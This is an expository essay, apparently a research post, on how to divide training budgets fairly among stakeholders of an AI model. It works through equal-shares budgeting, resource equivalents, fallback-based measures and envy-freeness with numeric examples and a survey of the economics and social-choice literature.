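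*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) reports that cities in Switzerland and Poland have tried the method, and that in Aarau it selected 17 projects, 10 more than greedy approval would have. But the projects it selects tend to be less popular, and it is likely to drop some of the most popular projects that greedy approval would fund. In *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024) think that strict proportionality can be wasteful in this way, and propose a variant that lets voters overspend within limits.

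### How equal real budgets can be

Maly and colleagues tested how close real participatory-budgeting elections could come to giving everyone a fair share. They used 353 elections from the online collection Pabulib, leaving out those with more than 65 projects and those in which the city could afford nothing or everything. For each election, a solver searched for the set of projects that came closest to this ideal. It took too long on only three further elections, so NP-completeness is perhaps not the main obstacle for a budget with a few dozen items.

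They measured closeness in two ways. The first was the average fraction of their fair share that voters received, ignoring any excess:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left\{\frac{\text{share}_i(\pi)}{\text{fair share}_i},\,1\right\}$$

Even the best choice of projects gave voters on average only about 45% of their fair share in votes with few projects, and about 75% in votes with many. There was only one vote in which everyone could get their full fair share, and it had 3 projects and 198 voters. The second measure was the average gap between a voter's share and their fair share, which also penalised spending too much on someone. On this measure, the best choice typically closed about half of the gap there would be if the city funded nothing.

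Lowering the target to a fifth of each person's fair share improved the first measure by only around 10%. If most voters had fallen moderately short, this change would have raised the average a great deal, so the shortfall seems to fall mainly on people who get next to nothing.

They also tried removing awkward projects before the search. Removing those that fewer than 1%, 5% or 10% of voters approved made little difference. Removing those whose supporters could not have paid for them out of equal portions helped, but this meant discarding from 30% of the projects in the largest votes to 70% in the smallest.

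A second experiment compared five voting rules with the best possible result. Greedy approval did very well on the first measure, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to greedy approval spending about 90% of the budget, while the versions of equal shares spend only about 40%, and extra spending can never lower that measure. On the second measure, equal shares beat sequential Phragmén, another proportional rule. The share-based variant did slightly worse than a version that assumes satisfaction is proportional to cost, which is one of the two assumptions that Maly and colleagues reject. The two versions performed similarly partly because both fund projects in order of their number of supporters while everyone can still afford an equal split. The share-based variant follows this order because the researchers broke ties that way.

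### What would be the budget in training?

Nobody appears to have published a training method that gives each stakeholder an equal share of a budget, although one may exist under another name. In one possible version, the projects would be behaviours, such as describing images accurately or writing verse that scans. The developer would ask stakeholders which behaviours they want, then deduct the part of the budget that each behaviour uses from the shares of the people who want it. The budget could be human annotation, training examples, computing power or how far the trained model may move from its base model.

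The closest published work is on annotation. Ding and colleagues divide a fixed number of human labels between people, but they use a power-type objective rather than equal shares. One of their baselines picks comparisons at random, which gives everyone roughly the same number of labels. In one collection of simulated people, labels for the worst-represented tenth were 81.8% accurate under this baseline and 87.5% accurate under their own method, set to maximise the ordinary mean. Part of that gap must arise because the baseline wastes labels on comparisons that the AI system already guesses correctly. A fairer test of equal division would give everyone the same number of labels but choose each person's most informative comparisons.

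How the labels were divided mattered much less after training. In two of the collections, changing the exponent and the extra weight for a designated group moved the trained model's scores by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data. The model is also given a profile of the person it is answering, so it can treat people differently. Without profiles, A and B could supply equal numbers of labels and the model could still end up doing what B wants. Equal annotation gives them equal input, but it doesn't ensure that the model serves them equally.

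Training examples are closer to the money a city spends on a park, since a developer could estimate how many a behaviour needs. The number of examples also largely determines the computing power needed for training. But the examples needed for different behaviours don't add up as neatly as the costs of parks. Examples of one language may reduce the number needed for a related language, and examples of one behaviour may undo another. Rey and Maly list interacting projects and uncertain costs among the extensions of the standard participatory budgeting model, so some tools for this exist. The developer would still need to find out how many examples the behaviours need, probably by training several versions of the model.

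The permitted distance from the base model behaves differently from the other resources. Developers usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses:

$$D=\sum_x P(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

$P(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ arrives, $\pi$ is the trained model, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model. If the base model shows a behaviour with probability $q$ on some prompt, training it to show the behaviour every time uses at least $\ln(1/q)$ nats of KL divergence on that prompt. If the base model writes verse that scans in 1 of 20 attempts, for example, the minimum is about 3 nats.

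Suppose $m$ of $n$ people want verse and ask for nothing else, and everyone sends equally many prompts. Verse then makes up a fraction $m/n$ of all prompts and takes $3m/n$ out of the budget, or $3/n$ per supporter. Each supporter's share of the budget is $b/n$, which is enough whenever $b$ is at least 3. The number of supporters doesn't matter here, because the behaviour is used only as often as they ask for it. It does matter for behaviours that affect every answer, such as a more formal tone. If such a behaviour also takes 3 out of the budget on each prompt, the $m$ supporters must each contribute $3/m$, and their shares are enough only if they make up at least a fraction $3/b$ of the population.

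*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also treats the permitted distance as a finite budget, and shows that ordinary RLHF can use it badly. In its example, the budget lets the model move probability freely between two responses. RLHF puts almost all the probability on the response with the higher fitted reward, although the other is far more useful to people. A developer could therefore give two stakeholders equal shares of this budget and waste one stakeholder's share.

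All of these budgets leave out disagreements that take no resources to settle. The three responses X, Y and Z may be equally easy to teach, yet half of the people want X and the other half want Z. If each half has enough budget for its favourite, equal shares would fund both, but the model can give only one, whereas a city can usually build both a cycle lane and a car park. Approval ballots also don't let people object to behaviours, even though people sharing a model have to live with the ones they dislike.

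### Words as a budget

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes a method that uses a language model and gives participants equal shares, though it selects text and doesn't train anything. The method produces a short list of statements meant to represent a group's opinions in proportion. The list has a word limit, and each participant controls an equal number of words. GPT-4o writes candidate statements and predicts who would approve of them. If enough people strongly approve of a statement for their combined words to cover its length, the method adds it and removes just enough of those supporters to cover it from the pool. It then repeats this, gradually accepting weaker approval.

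They tested this on reviews of medicines, with 80 people and 160 words (2 words each), and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky, with 41 people and 164 words (4 each). GPT-4o, not the participants, scored how satisfied each person would be with the statement that represented them. It did so through a different prompt from the one used in the method, and its answers to the two prompts correlated only weakly. On a scale from 1 to 6, average satisfaction was between 3.4 and 3.9, generally 10–40% better than with four other methods. One of these, a version of the same method that chose five statements of any length, did worse even though its lists were two to three times as long, partly because five statements left some people with one they disliked.

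A developer could give such a list to a model as written principles. But the list may contain opposing opinions, each given space in proportion to its number of supporters, and nothing ensures that a model trained on the list would act on them in those proportions.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language of resources differently, treating the rewards themselves as the resource. The recipients are usually kinds of data, such as long and short responses, or examples about helpfulness and examples about harmlessness. Each receives the gap between the reward for its preferred response and the reward for its rejected one, and training favours a more even distribution of these gaps. This addresses a real fault in reward models, which may score a bad response of one kind above a good response of another. But Ouyang and colleagues drop the limit on the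 total, because rewards are only numbers and their supply is infinite. Even if the recipients were people, evening out their rewards would even out their estimated satisfaction without accounting for what the developer spent on them.

### Expensive tastes and rare needs

Suppose that A and B share a model with a budget of 24 units. Each behaviour A wants uses 2 units, each behaviour B wants uses 6, and each person's satisfaction is the number of their behaviours that the model has. Maximin gives them three behaviours each, using 6 units for A and 18 for B, the same ratio as when they divided 12 units of effort. If each person instead gets an equal share of 12 units, A gets six behaviours and B gets two. B's expensive taste no longer brings him extra resources, and neither can get more by claiming to be dissatisfied, because nobody asks how satisfied they are. Someone could still gain by leaving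 a popular behaviour off her ballot, so that it comes out of other people's shares.

Methods that adjust a shared model according to satisfaction lack this protection. *APPA* (2026), for example, trains one model for several groups and gives more weight to groups whose past rewards were low. It improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over simple averaging. But a group whose rewards are low because its wishes are hard to meet will keep getting more weight.

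The labeller who rejects nearly everything fares much worse under the fair share than under maximin. Because she approves almost no behaviours, the second term in the definition of her fair share is close to zero, which leaves her with almost no claim on the budget.

A taste can be expensive in a shared model because few people have it, whereas in Dworkin's auction a second claret drinker doubled the price. When a second person wants the same behaviour from the model, each has to contribute only half the resources it requires, so people gain by recruiting others who want it too. A large group can therefore obtain a behaviour that requires many resources with a small contribution from each member, while someone alone in wanting even a modest behaviour may not have enough to obtain it.

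That makes the share hard on rare needs. Suppose ten people have a budget of 60,000 training examples, or 6,000 each:

| Behaviour | Examples needed | Supporters | Examples per supporter | Can the supporters pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain code clearly | 24,000 | 8 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Write metrical verse | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 | No |
| Describe images | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 | No |
| Serve a small language | 18,000 | 2 | 9,000 | No |

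The method treats the blind user and the lover of verse alike because their numbers are the same. Under the condition for entitled groups, a behaviour that needs a fifth of the budget needs support from a fifth of the people, whether they want it for pleasure or can't use the system without it. A larger budget helps blind users because describing images then takes up a smaller share of it, but a larger population doesn't help if they remain the same small fraction of it.

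Here, 36,000 examples are left over, enough for any two of the three remaining behaviours but not for all three. The equal shares rule has already stopped, so the developer has to choose between them without its guidance. Choosing by popularity would favour the language. Letting supporters exceed their shares, as Papasotiropoulos and colleagues propose, would also favour the language, because its supporters are closest to covering the examples it needs.

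The other nine people could approve image descriptions out of solidarity, which would then use 1,200 examples from each person's portion. The developer could get the same result without relying on their goodwill by taking 1,200 examples from everyone's portion before the vote. Each person would have 4,800 left, and the eight who want code explained would still have enough for it between them. This deduction is in effect Dworkin's insurance premium, which the share lacks. To set it, the developer would have to decide that describing images is a need and metrical verse is a taste, and nothing in the ballots or the number of examples each requires distinguishes them.

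## Can satisfaction be re-measured in units of resources?

Counting what the developer spends on each person leaves out whether the spending suits them. Suppose a personalised system has 12 units of effort for factual accuracy ($f$) and 12 for tone ($t$). A cares twice as much about accuracy as about tone, so her satisfaction is $2f+t$. B is the reverse, and his is $f+2t$. In all three of these divisions, each of them gets 12 units:

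| Division | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction | Resource equivalent of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets all the accuracy, B all the tone | 24 | 24 | 2/3 |
| Each gets half of both | 18 | 18 | 1/2 |
| A gets all the tone, B all the accuracy | 12 | 12 | 1/3 |

The last column measures how well off they are in units of resources. A and B each value the full 12 units of both kinds at 36, so either of them with a satisfaction of 24 is as well off as they would be with two thirds of everything. That fraction is their resource equivalent. A developer could keep the power mean and apply it to these fractions instead of to satisfaction.

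### Egalitarian equivalence

Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*, proposed dividing goods so that everyone finds their own bundle exactly as good as a fraction of the total that is the same for everyone. All three divisions in the table meet this condition. They also required efficiency, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and only the first division is efficient.

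Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, turn the idea into a ranking of all divisions. If $\Omega$ is the total of each resource and $z_i$ is person $i$'s bundle, her resource equivalent is the number $\lambda_i$ for which

$$z_i \sim_i \lambda_i\,\Omega,$$

where $\sim_i$ means that she finds the two equally good. The better division is the one whose lowest $\lambda_i$ is higher. If the lowest are equal, the second lowest decide, and so on, a refinement of maximin called leximin. A complete ranking is useful because the best division is often out of reach, and a developer with three half-finished systems needs to know which of the three is fairest.

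They measure people's situations this way because they agree with Rawls that justice is about allocating resources, not subjective satisfaction, but don't want to overrule people about what matters to them. Wealth and life expectancy leave out a person's own view of her life, while happiness scores measure only that view. With resource equivalents, A's own preferences determine how much accuracy makes up for a lack of tone, and the result is still an amount of resources.

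The measure also needs no comparison of satisfaction between people. Arrow's theorem rules out every reasonable rule without such comparisons if the ranking of two divisions must depend only on how people rank those two. *Fair social orderings* (2007), by the same two economists, avoids this result by using more of each person's preferences. To find A's resource equivalent, the developer has to ask how she would compare her bundle with fractions of the total, which may appear in neither division. The theory keeps a weaker version of Arrow's condition. The ranking may also depend on which other bundles each person finds exactly as good as the ones they would get, but on nothing else about their preferences.

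In *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, Fleurbaey (2004) derives the measure from conditions on the ranking. Under the most distinctive condition, an equal split must rank at least as high as any division that leaves some of every resource unused and gives one person the least of everything. Any ranking that meets this condition and four more familiar ones must agree with maximin over resource equivalents wherever maximin ranks one division strictly above another. A rival criterion measures people's bundles after they trade at market prices, and its best divisions are those of an auction with equal budgets, like Dworkin's. Fleurbaey rejects that rival when some people prefer extremes to mixtures, such as someone who would rather have a model fluent in one language than half fluent in two.

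### Which exponent?

Averaging resource equivalents with a moderate exponent, such as $p=-1$, conflicts with a mild principle about transfers. Suppose two people both need accuracy and tone in equal amounts, so the one they have less of determines how well off they are. The richer person has 8 units of accuracy and 6 of tone, and the poorer has 3 and 3.5. The developer moves 0.1 units of accuracy and 1 unit of tone from the richer to the poorer. Anyone with a slight preference for equality should accept this transfer, because nothing is lost and the richer person still has more of both. But the richer person's level falls from 6 to 5, while the poorer person's rises only from 3 to 3.1. A power mean with $p=-2$ rejects the transfer, and one with $p=-3$ accepts it. If the transfer included only 0.01 units of accuracy, $p=-3$ would reject it too, and only the minimum accepts every transfer of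 this kind.

The legal scholar Adler explains the general theorem in his review *Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*. Suppose a ranking accepts such transfers between people with the same preferences, treats two divisions as equal when everyone is indifferent between them, and meets the weakened form of Arrow's condition. It must then accept any gain for the poorer person, however much the richer one loses, as long as the richer stays ahead. Fleurbaey and Maniquet argue that absolute priority for the worst-off is less radical than it sounds, because much depends on how one identifies the worst-off. Adler prefers comparable satisfaction numbers, which allow any degree of priority, but he concedes there is no agreed way to obtain them.

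### False reports and thresholds

If A divides all her numbers by three, her satisfaction with the accuracy effort falls from 24 to 8 and her satisfaction with the full bundle falls from 36 to 12. Her resource equivalent is still 2/3. *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* requires a much stronger form of this, in which the ranking must stay the same when any increasing function is applied to each person's numbers, even a different function for each person. Jill's high standards and the gloomy labeller's low scores therefore make no difference, provided that their preferences between bundles don't change.

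A can still gain by lying about her trade-offs. If she reports $1.1f+t$, all of the accuracy effort seems to be worth 13.2 to her out of a possible 25.2, or 52% of the total. Maximin then gives her $x$ units of the tone effort as well, where

$$\frac{13.2+x}{25.2}=\frac{12-x}{18}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=1.5.$$

Both now appear to have 58% of the total. A's true satisfaction has risen from 24 to 25.5, and B's has dropped from 24 to 21. A would gain more from a larger lie, getting almost 3 extra units if she claimed that accuracy mattered to her only slightly more than half as much as tone, which is nearly B's taste. But she has to know which way to lie. If she exaggerated how much she values accuracy and reported $3f+t$, she would lose about 0.9 units of accuracy.

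Even the largest of these lies leaves B with about 9 units of tone and a satisfaction of 18, as much as he would get from an equal split. In general, anyone who reports honestly does at least as well as under an equal split, because an equal split among $n$ people gives each of them a resource equivalent of $1/n$, and maximin never chooses a division that gives anyone less. Maximin over reported satisfaction doesn't guarantee this. When A and B were dividing a single kind of effort, A could have left B with 2.8 of the 12 units by reporting a tenth of her satisfaction.

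A would have gained nothing in Dworkin's auction by claiming $1.1f+t$, because the two kinds of effort would have had equal prices and she would still have bought only accuracy. She could gain in the auction only by claiming to prefer tone. The geometric mean of reported satisfaction gives the same results as the auction in this example, so the possibility of small lies about trade-offs is a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

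The geometric mean ($p=0$) also ignores the unit in which people report, but it divides resources differently from resource equivalents when a taste has a threshold. Suppose A and B share 12 units of one kind of effort, and each unit adds 1 to the recipient's satisfaction, except that B gets nothing from his first 4. The geometric mean is largest when A gets 4 units and B gets 8. With only one kind of effort, a resource equivalent is a fraction of the 12 units, so equal resource equivalents give them 6 each. A's satisfaction is then 6 and B's is 2. B can no longer gain by inventing a threshold, which at $p=0$ would have given him 2 extra units.

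B gets the same 6 units whether his threshold comes from disliking anything unpolished or from the effort of making the system usable for a blind person. The division depends on what the developer counts as a resource. If it is computation, A and the speaker of a language in which everything needs three times as much computation get 6 units each. A developer who counts finished text instead has decided that the speaker's language is not an expensive taste. Equal amounts of text require 3 units of computation for A and 9 for her, which is the division that maximin over satisfaction gave.

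### A chance of getting one's own way

People who share a model don't have bundles of their own. *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good* (Maniquet and Sprumont, 2004) applies a version of the measure to a good that many people can use at once. It measures a person's welfare by the quantity of the good that would leave her as well off as she is now if she got it for free. Someone who spent two evenings labelling data for a model that is right 95% of the time might be just as content with a free one that is right 90% of the time, and her welfare would then be 90%. This works for qualities that everyone wants more of, but it can't settle a dispute in which half the people want response X and half want response Z.

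For disputes like that, a probability can take the place of the standard bundle. The developer picks a common fallback, such as the base model, and asks what chance of getting her own best policy, with the fallback otherwise, a stakeholder would find exactly as good as the actual policy. If she judges gambles by their average satisfaction, the answer is

$$q_i=\frac{u_i(\text{actual})-u_i(\text{fallback})}{u_i(\text{own best})-u_i(\text{fallback})}.$$

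Adding a constant to all her scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves $q_i$ unchanged, so she no longer gains anything by choosing less consistently. It also means that choices between pairs of responses contain enough information to estimate $q_i$, provided that the fitted scores also describe her attitude to gambles.

Suppose C and D have to share one of two candidate models:

| | C's satisfaction | D's satisfaction | C's equivalent chance | D's equivalent chance |
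|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Model 1 | 6 | 7 | 60% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 8 | 5 | 80% | 50% |
| Own best policy | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Maximin picks Model 1, because its lower figure is 60% and Model 2's is 50%.

The formula rescales each person's satisfaction between the value of the fallback and the value of their best policy, and a stakeholder can lie about either. C prefers Model 2, and she can make maximin switch to it while telling the truth about both models on offer. If she claims that her best policy would be worth 15 to her, her figures for Models 1 and 2 become 40% and 53%, and maximin switches. It also switches if she claims that the fallback is already worth 3, which makes her figures 43% and 71%.

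Sprumont (2012), in *On relative egalitarianism*, analyses a similar measure that also ranks policies by leximin but replaces the common fallback with each person's own worst option. His central condition is that if some people prefer $a$ to $b$, everyone else prefers $b$ to $a$, and all of them place a compromise $c$ in between, then $c$ should rank at least as high as the lower-ranked of $a$ and $b$. He also requires the ranking of existing options to stay the same when new options change nobody's best or worst, mainly because this makes the rule easier to use. Only his measure satisfies these two conditions together with three fairly standard ones. He considers only options that are feasible and ethically acceptable, so a policy that would be wrong to train can't count as anyone's best.

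The endpoints can also move without anyone lying. If a new training technique made possible a policy that C honestly valued at 15, maximin would switch to Model 2 just as it did when she lied, even though neither model had changed. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) trace this objection to Arrow in *Fair Utilitarianism*. Sprumont thinks a fair rule needs some of this flexibility. If X and Y are the only options and two people disagree about which is better, neither should rank above the other. If a third option Z becomes available, which the person who prefers Y to X likes best and the other likes least, Y becomes a compromise and should rank above X.

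People also dispute whether one person's best policy should count for as much as another's. C may depend on the model for her work, while D uses it for pub quizzes. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that defenders of the rescaling treat the endpoints as equal because they think this is fair, not because they claim the endpoints feel the same to everyone. Dworkin might accept that answer, since it gives everyone an equal claim on the outcome however strongly they feel. But the rescaling gives the same claim to a stakeholder whom the fallback already serves almost perfectly. If she values the fallback at 9 and her best policy at 10, a model worth 9.5 to her counts as only a 50% chance, and under maximin she has as strong a claim to improvement as someone who values the fallback at 0, the same model at 5 and her best policy at 10.

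### Is the standard bundle arbitrary?

The measure depends on which bundle the developer uses as the standard. Suppose the developer in the two-effort example measures everyone in units of accuracy alone. A's 12 units of accuracy count as 12, but B's 12 units of tone are as good to him as 24 units of accuracy, so he looks twice as well off as she does. Maximin then moves 4.8 units of tone from B to A. Her satisfaction rises to 28.8 and his falls to 14.4, which is less than the 18 he would get from an equal split. If tone is the standard, their results are swapped. People look worse off when the standard is what they like most, because they need less of it to match what they already have.

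Fleurbaey and Maniquet use the total resources to be divided as the standard bundle. This choice guarantees honest people at least the value of an equal split. Adler describes a theorem from their book that supports it. A ranking that ignores the total and always favours a division everyone prefers may fail to choose an equal split even where that split is efficient. Only the proportions of resources in the total matter, so doubling every resource changes no rankings.

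Adler still finds it puzzling that the ranking should depend on the total. He thinks one should decide which divisions are better before asking which are feasible. Suppose A has the 12 units of accuracy, B has the 12 units of tone, and the developer sets aside another 12 units of tone that nobody has received yet. A's resource equivalent falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and B's falls from 2/3 to 2/5, so B now counts as worse off, although neither has gained or lost anything. One could reply that B now has a smaller part of what he could have had. In AI training, however, the developer sets the total, and could change who counts as worst off by changing the total amount of tone.

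A fixed standard avoids that problem, but somebody then has to choose it. Maniquet and Moramarco (2022), in *On the measurement of well-being with reference consumption*, consider a bundle at the poverty line, an index of needs or the average consumption of some group. They prove that if the measure can depend only on the reference bundle and the person's preferences about her own bundle, then the only measure that satisfies their basic axioms is the fraction of the reference bundle that she would find as good as her own. The theorem doesn't determine what the reference bundle should contain. Converting bundles into money requires a similar choice of reference prices, and they say that how to choose those remains largely unanswered.

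A shared model has no total to use as the standard, and the choice of fallback can decide the outcome. If the developer uses its current product as the fallback instead of the base model, and C values that product at 5 and D at 2, then C's figures become 20% for Model 1 and 60% for Model 2, while D's become 63% and 38%. Maximin then chooses Model 2, even though everyone has reported honestly. Using each person's own worst option, as Sprumont does, removes the need for a common fallback, but the developer then has to decide which policies are acceptable enough to count as anyone's worst.

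## When does envy-freeness say anything about a trained model?

Envy-freeness needs neither a standard bundle nor a fallback, because people compare what they received only with what others received. If $z_i$ is what person $i$ received and $u_i$ is her satisfaction, a division is envy-free when

$$u_i(z_i)\ \ge\ u_i(z_j)\qquad\text{for every pair of people } i \text{ and } j.$$

Both sides of each inequality use the same person's satisfaction, so the developer never compares A's numbers with B's. As with resource equivalents, applying an increasing function to one person's numbers doesn't change the result.

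When A and B divide 12 units of effort, maximin gives A 3 units and B 9. Both then have a satisfaction of 3, but A envies B because his 9 units would give her a satisfaction of 9. B doesn't envy A, since her 3 units would give him a satisfaction of only 1. If each has 6 units, neither envies the other. When there is a single kind of effort and everyone wants more of it, only an equal division is envy-free, however much effort B's wishes take.

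More divisions are envy-free when there are several kinds of effort. Suppose again that there are 12 units for accuracy and 12 for tone, that A's satisfaction is $2f+t$ and that B's is $f+2t$. An equal split is envy-free, and so is giving A all the accuracy units and B all the tone units. The reverse is not envy-free, because each would be twice as satisfied with the other's bundle. Counting units would not reveal this mismatch, since each still gets 12.

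It doesn't single out one division, though. A could have all the accuracy effort and up to 3 units of the tone effort without B envying her. If she has 3, his remaining 9 units are worth 18 to him, the same as her bundle or an equal split would be. If people's satisfactions add up across units and nothing is left over, an envy-free division among $n$ people gives each person at least $1/n$ of what the whole would be worth to her, because her own bundle has to be worth at least as much to her as the average bundle.

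### A market with equal budgets

Giving A and B 1 unit each and throwing away the other 10 is also envy-free. The standard way to reach a division that is both envy-free and efficient is competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, as in Dworkin's auction. The developer gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money and adjusts the price of each kind of effort until people want to buy exactly what is available.

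The result is envy-free for the same reason as the auction, and it is also efficient. Suppose another division made one person better off and nobody worse off. Her new bundle would have to cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it, and everyone else's would have to cost at least their budget. Together the bundles would cost more than the combined budgets, but at these prices everything available costs exactly that total.

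Suppose a third stakeholder with A's tastes joins A and B, and each of the three has 12 tokens. Accuracy then costs 2 tokens a unit and tone costs 1. A and the third stakeholder each get 6 units of accuracy, and B gets all 12 units of tone. A values her own bundle and B's at 12 each, so she only just avoids envying him.

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) note in *Fair Public Decision Making* that, for divisible goods, a market with equal budgets gives the same result as maximising the product of people's satisfactions. This is equivalent to maximising their geometric mean, the power mean at $p=0$. The result holds when satisfactions add up across units, but not when they have thresholds. Suppose two people divide 12 units, and one gets no satisfaction from her first 2. Maximising the geometric mean gives her 7 units and her neighbour 5, so the neighbour envies her. The market would give them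 6 each, although participants can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

If a developer can afford to build only one personal version of a system, whoever goes without it will envy whoever gets it. When goods can't be divided like this, researchers often settle for envy-freeness up to one good, which allows envy as long as removing one item from the envied person's bundle would end it. An allocation that maximises the product of satisfactions also meets this weaker condition.

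### Why every shared model passes

Everyone who uses a shared model receives the same policy $\pi$, so the envy-freeness condition becomes $u_i(\pi)\ge u_i(\pi)$, which every policy satisfies. For example, if the model always gives response X, which half of the population values at 1 and the other half at 0, nobody envies anybody. The same is true if the model is trained only on one group's wishes or is useless to everyone.

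Conitzer and colleagues explain this with a couple choosing a restaurant. Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian. If they go to an Indian restaurant, Alice has no reason to envy Bob, because she would be eating the same food if they swapped places.

People send a shared model different prompts and get different answers. But if a speaker of a small language traded places with an English speaker, she would bring her own prompts and get the same poor answers. To show that the model serves her worse, the developer has to compare how well it serves each of them, which envy-freeness does not do.

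### Taking turns over disputed behaviours

Alice and Bob may also be choosing a film, and Bob could accept Italian food if he gets to pick the film. Conitzer and colleagues use this idea to define fairness for a group that decides several issues together. They replace envy-freeness with guarantees based on how satisfied each person would be if she controlled her part of the decisions.

Suppose $n$ people have to settle $m$ issues. Let $v_{(1)}\ge v_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge v_{(m)}$ be what one person would get from having her own way on each issue, from the most valuable to the least, and let $k$ be $m/n$ rounded down. The guarantees are:

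$$\text{proportional share}=\frac{1}{n}\left(v_{(1)}+\dots+v_{(m)}\right)$$

$$\text{round robin share}=v_{(n)}+v_{(2n)}+\dots+v_{(kn)}$$

$$\text{pessimistic proportional share}=v_{(m-k+1)}+\dots+v_{(m)}$$

The proportional share is $1/n$ of what she would get if she decided every issue. The round robin share is what she is guaranteed if people take turns deciding one issue each and she always goes last. The pessimistic proportional share is what she would get from deciding the $k$ issues she cares about least.

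Suppose A and B share a model and disagree about four of its behaviours. Each gets the value shown if the model follows their wish, and nothing if it follows the other's.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 12 | 12 |
| Length of answers | 4 | 2 |
| When to refuse | 2 | 5 |
| Citing sources | 2 | 1 |
| *Proportional share* | 10 | 10 |
| *Round robin share* | 6 | 6 |
| *Pessimistic proportional share* | 4 | 3 |

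Whoever loses on tone can get at most 8, so the model can't give both A and B their proportional share. If it follows A on tone and length, and B on refusals and sources, they get 16 and 6, which meets the other two guarantees. If it also follows A on sources, B drops to 5, which is below his round robin share but above his pessimistic share. A model that follows A on everything meets neither of those two guarantees.

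Such a model still meets another guarantee that Conitzer and colleagues propose, proportionality up to one issue. It requires only that changing one decision in a person's favour would bring her to her proportional share. B gets nothing from this model, but changing the tone would give him 12, more than his share of 10. The guarantee is too weak when one issue matters far more than the rest.

Taking turns always meets the round robin share, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose two people face two issues, and on each issue both value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. If they take turns, each gets a total of 1, but the two compromises would give each of them 1.8. Leximin avoids this waste and still meets the round robin share if each person's satisfaction is first divided by their own round robin share. Taking turns gives everyone at least 1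 on that scale, so leximin, which maximises the lowest value, must do so too. Maximising the product of people's satisfactions is also efficient, but in general it guarantees only $1/n$ of the round robin share. No fast method can combine efficiency with either guarantee unless every NP-complete problem can also be solved fast.

The bigger problem for a developer is having more people than disputed behaviours. With 1,000 stakeholders and 50 disputed behaviours, $k$, the round robin share and the pessimistic proportional share are all zero, so a model that serves only one group passes again. The developer could sort people into five blocs and let each bloc decide ten behaviours, but a bloc of 5 people would have as much say as a bloc of 500.

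What can be achieved fairly also depends on how the issues are listed. If the developer splits tone into tone in conversation and tone in documents, each worth 6 to both people, their round robin shares rise from 6 to 8. The model can now give both people their proportional shares as well, for example by following A on conversational tone and length and B on the rest. So a dispute that looks impossible to settle fairly may only need a finer list, but whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the outcome.

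### Envy-free classification

People can envy each other's versions of a personalised system, because the versions differ. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2018) studies this for classifiers, which assign each person an outcome from a fixed list, such as a credit card offer or a job advertisement. In the paper's example, the classifier offers Bob a card with a higher annual fee than Alice's. This is fair if Bob prefers his own card, perhaps because its rewards suit him better.

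A classifier $h$ may choose at random, so $h(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which person $x$ gets each outcome, and $u(x,h(x))$ is her average satisfaction. The classifier is envy-free on a group of people if

$$u(x,h(x))\ \ge\ u(x,h(x'))\qquad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x' \text{ in the group}.$$

The approximate version has two tolerances. A classifier is $(\alpha,\beta)$-envy-free if, for two people drawn at random from the population,

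$$\Pr\big(u(x,h(x))<u(x,h(x'))-\beta\big)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, setting $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$ means that at most 5% of random pairs may have one person who would gain more than 0.1 from the other's outcome. The tolerance $\beta$ means the same for everyone only if people's scales are comparable, which the exact definition doesn't require. For example, someone who uses only the lower tenth of the scale can never envy anyone by more than 0.1.

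Either way, the developer has to know what people think of outcomes they did not receive. Balcan and colleagues consider this feasible, since advertisers can estimate how likely someone is to click on an advertisement she hasn't seen. If a developer offers five versions of a language model, each person could try them all, but if every user has her own version, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of users.

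Many people can receive the same outcome, so a developer could give everyone their favourite, and no one would envy anyone else. Envy-freeness matters when the developer has other aims, such as earning money from an advertisement or saving computation. The developer must then pursue those aims as far as possible without making anyone envious.

A developer can check envy only for a sample of people, and a model that leaves nobody in the sample envious may still leave others envious. Balcan and colleagues prove that this can happen even with an enormous sample. They describe people by $q$ features and place one person in each of $4^q$ cells. A coin toss decides which of two outcomes each person prefers. The developer sees half of these people (about 550 billion if there are 20 features) and gives them their favourites, but can only guess for the other half. About half of the guesses are wrong,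 and everyone who gets the wrong outcome envies those who got the other one.

Real preferences are more regular than coin tosses, and the positive result depends on a simple rule. The relevant measure of simplicity is the rule's Natarajan dimension, roughly the largest number of people whose outcomes it can switch independently. For a rule that scores each outcome by a weighted sum of $q$ features, the dimension is at most $q$. If the classifier mixes $m$ rules of dimension $d$, the number of pairs it must be checked on grows roughly with $dm^2/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the desired precision. A classifier that is $(\alpha,\beta)$-envy-free on the sample is then very probably $(\alpha+7\gamma,\ \beta+4\gamma)$-envy-free in the population. At $\gamma=0.01$, the factor $1/\gamma^2$ is 10,000. This could work for a simple rule that assigns users to one of five versions, but it offers little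 assurance about a system that writes different text for everyone.

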